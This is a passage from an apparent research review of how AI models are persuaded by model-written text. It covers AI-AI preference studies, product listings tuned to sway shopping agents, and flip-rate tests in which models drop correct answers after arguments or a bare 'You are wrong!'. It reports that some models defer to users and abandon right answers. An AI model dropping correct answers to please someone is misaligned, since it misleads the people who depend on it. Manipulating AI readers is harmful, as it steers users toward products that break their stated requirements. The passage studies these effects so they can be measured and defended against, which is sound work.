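Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, questioned whether the gap reflects authorship. The readers weren't told who had written each text, so they may have responded to polish or a familiar style instead. Yu suggested repeating the test with expert human writers. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that professionals often write product descriptions and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. They also count as bias only the part of the models' preference that exceeds the human preference, so a quality difference that people notice wouldn't count.

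They accept that the models may be reacting to style, but think it is still a mistake to treat prose style as evidence about the product. They add that one could describe the main result as models communicating with AI agents more effectively than people do. Whether to call this "bias" matters less here, because a writer who wants to influence a model gains the same advantage either way.

### A shared taste, and why it differs from tuning

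If each model liked only its own prose, a persuasive AI system would have to know which model was reading. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this with Laurito and colleagues' published counts. He modelled the share of choices $y_{ij}$ that reader $j$ gives to text from writer $i$ as:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ measures how attractive writer $i$'s text is to every reader, and $b_j$ measures how much reader $j$ favors any model-written text. The own-model premium $\gamma$ applies only when a model reads its own writing, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. Pooled over products, papers and films, $\gamma$ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A premium of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. By contrast, all five readers chose GPT-4's product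 descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time.

Žatuchin discloses that he has a commercial interest in whether models prefer the same writing, because he runs a company that measures how AI engines describe brands. His counts are public. Results differ in other settings. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* describes a working paper by Jiannan Xu in which screening models favoured résumés from the same model over those from people or rival models. In a test by Yang, Hu and colleagues that Žatuchin reviews, eight of 20 model judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

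Models may find each other's writing convincing because they weigh similar things when they read. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) found that people and models respond to the same strong persuasive cues but differ on finer ones. New content and assertive language sway people more, while models favour closeness to the topic and surface formatting. A copywriter who has learned from human customers may therefore misjudge some of what persuades a model.

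If a model generally prefers model-written text, that preference helps any such text, even text not written to persuade, but gives it no advantage over a rival that is also model-written. Tuned text, which its writer has picked from many attempts for its effect on a reader, can beat other model-written text, though it may lose that advantage with a new reader.

*GEO-Bench* (2026) helps separate the two. The same small model's snippets gained over three times as much with feedback as without it, and a preference for model prose can't explain that difference. Model prose also didn't help much by itself, since GPT-4o mini's fluency and simplicity rewrites barely changed their targets' rankings. This seems at odds with Laurito and colleagues' result for products, though their readers compared two accounts of one product, while the benchmark's readers ranked up to ten different products.

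The two also need different remedies. Paraphrasing every listing with one model would remove most of the advantage of model-written prose, but it might only weaken a tuned argument.

### Arguing a model out of a correct answer

A model that switches from one good coffee machine to another hasn't made a mistake. Exam questions offer a stricter test, because they have right answers. Researchers ask a model a question, keep the cases it gets right, show it an argument for a wrong option and ask again. If $a^*$ is the correct answer, the flip rate is:

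$$F = \Pr(\text{final answer} \neq a^* \mid \text{first answer} = a^*)$$

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, using seven persuasion techniques to mislead them over three turns. Even GPT-4o, the most resistant, kept its correct position in only 27% of cases. The first turn had the most effect, so persistence wasn't the main cause.

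These flips don't necessarily show skilled persuasion, because some models give way to almost anything. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), the challenge was a bare "You are wrong!" with no argument at all:

| Model | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 93 | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 30 | 23% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 14 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 14 | 8% |

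A fair measure of persuasive writing would subtract this baseline:

$$F_{\text{argument}} - F_{\text{contradiction}}$$

If a model-written argument flipped 75% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers, the writing could account for only about four percentage points of that. The same rate with Gemini 3 Pro would be much stronger evidence that the writing was persuasive. Claude also seems to give up its correct answers out of deference to the user, and it might not defer in the same way to a web page or another agent.

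Who wrote the argument may matter as well. *Who Flips?* (2026) describes a design that can isolate this effect. One model writes a case for a particular wrong option. In a fresh session, a reader, which may be the same model or a different one, answers the question unaided and then sees the argument. The design holds the question and the wrong option fixed while varying the argument's length, its source, and whether the prompt attributes it to the reader itself. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) covers far more questions, nearly 10,000, but the correct answer is always A and the target is always D, so a reader's bias toward certain letters could distort the flip rate.

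Other results cast doubt on whether skill at persuading one model carries over to others. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a "naive" persuader that offered only trivial arguments. Two of the targets were language models standing in for people, and both shifted toward the naive persuader's position. The ranking of the persuaders also varied by target, so a writer that does best with one reader may be mediocre with another.

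Larger models and reasoning models may be harder to persuade, according to earlier work cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). But a more accurate model isn't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in far more often than Llama 4 Scout when contradicted without any supporting argument, even though Llama answered fewer questions correctly to begin with. Smith and colleagues found that frontier models can also persuade their peers when told to, in simulated meeting negotiations and shared research projects.

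### Which steps the objections weaken

The average shifts are small. No method in *GEO-Bench* (2026) gained more than 0.099 with GPT-4o mini, which is less than one place in a list of ten, and most new titles in ACES had no measurable effect. These results mainly weaken the claim that a model can write influential text on demand. They weaken the conclusion less for a system with thousands of targets, which can rely on the few large successes, than for one that needs a particular approval and can't count on getting it.

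Most of the choices were also between near-equal products, for users with no firm requirements. Laurito and colleagues' shopping prompt forces a choice between two descriptions of the same thing, so even a faint preference decides it. This objection would limit the first step, and therefore the conclusion, to close calls. But firm requirements don't reliably protect the user, at least with the models tested by Wang and in the *SafeGEO* experiments. Praise led Wang's small models to pick tools that couldn't do the job when the obstacle was a numeric limit, and a warning in the prompt helped only one of the five models in an earlier round of tests. In the *SafeGEO* experiments, realistic edits made models' first choices break the buyer's requirements far more often.

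Larger writing models did no better than smaller ones in the one direct comparison. This doesn't undermine any of the argument's four steps, and it means the attack is cheaper to run, since a small model is enough. It does count against a claim often added to the argument, that the danger will grow as writing models become more capable. But the comparison can't settle that question, because it used one small reading model and no frontier writing model.

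The most serious gap seems to be the lack of skilled human competitors. It affects the first step, because without them we can't tell whether models are unusually good at writing for models or whether anyone who adapts to the reader would succeed. The human writers in Laurito and colleagues' study wrote for people and had no reason to consider what GPT-4 would choose.

The closest fair comparison of model and human persuaders tested them on human readers, not models. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people with an incentive to persuade tried to steer quiz takers toward a given answer, and Claude did better whether the answer was right or wrong. Even if people turned out to be equally good at persuading models, an AI system would still cost less.

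### An experiment that would decide it

The missing contest would have experienced copywriters, paid by results, and several language models edit listings for the same coffee machines. Each writer would get the same fact sheet, edit the same part of the listing and invent nothing. The readers would be current frontier models. Each writer would see a reader's choice the same number of times, say zero, five or 40. Some readers would be left out of this feedback stage to test whether the writing also sways models whose choices the writers hadn't seen.

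Every simulated user would state firm constraints, such as a price under $150 and a removable water tank. In some trials the target would be as good as its best rival, and in others it would break one constraint. With $f$ rounds of feedback and constraint condition $c$, the main result would be:

$$D(f,c) = \Pr(\text{target chosen} \mid \text{model writer}) - \Pr(\text{target chosen} \mid \text{human writer})$$

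A plain model-written description with no persuasive aim would control for the reader's standing preference. If $D$ is positive with no feedback but the plain description does just as well, the advantage comes from that preference. If $D$ grows with feedback, models are better than copywriters at learning what sways a reader. The researchers would also have to compare both groups' results with the unedited listing, because $D$ measures only the difference between the groups and would be zero if both were equally good at getting an unsuitable machine chosen.

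Žatuchin's power calculations suggest that the experiment would benefit more from adding reader models than from adding trials. A study with five models and 3,000 trials for each pairing of writer and reader has about an 85% chance of detecting a five-point own-model premium, and one with eight models and only 200 trials per pairing has about an 86% chance. This is because models differ from one another in ways that more trials can't average out.

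The most important trials would be those where the promoted product violates one of the user's requirements. If persuasive text sways the model between equally suitable products but almost never gets it to pick a $199 machine for someone with a $150 limit, users could protect themselves by stating what they need. If the model regularly picks that machine, then no matter who wrote the text, users would need a check that runs outside the model reading the listings.
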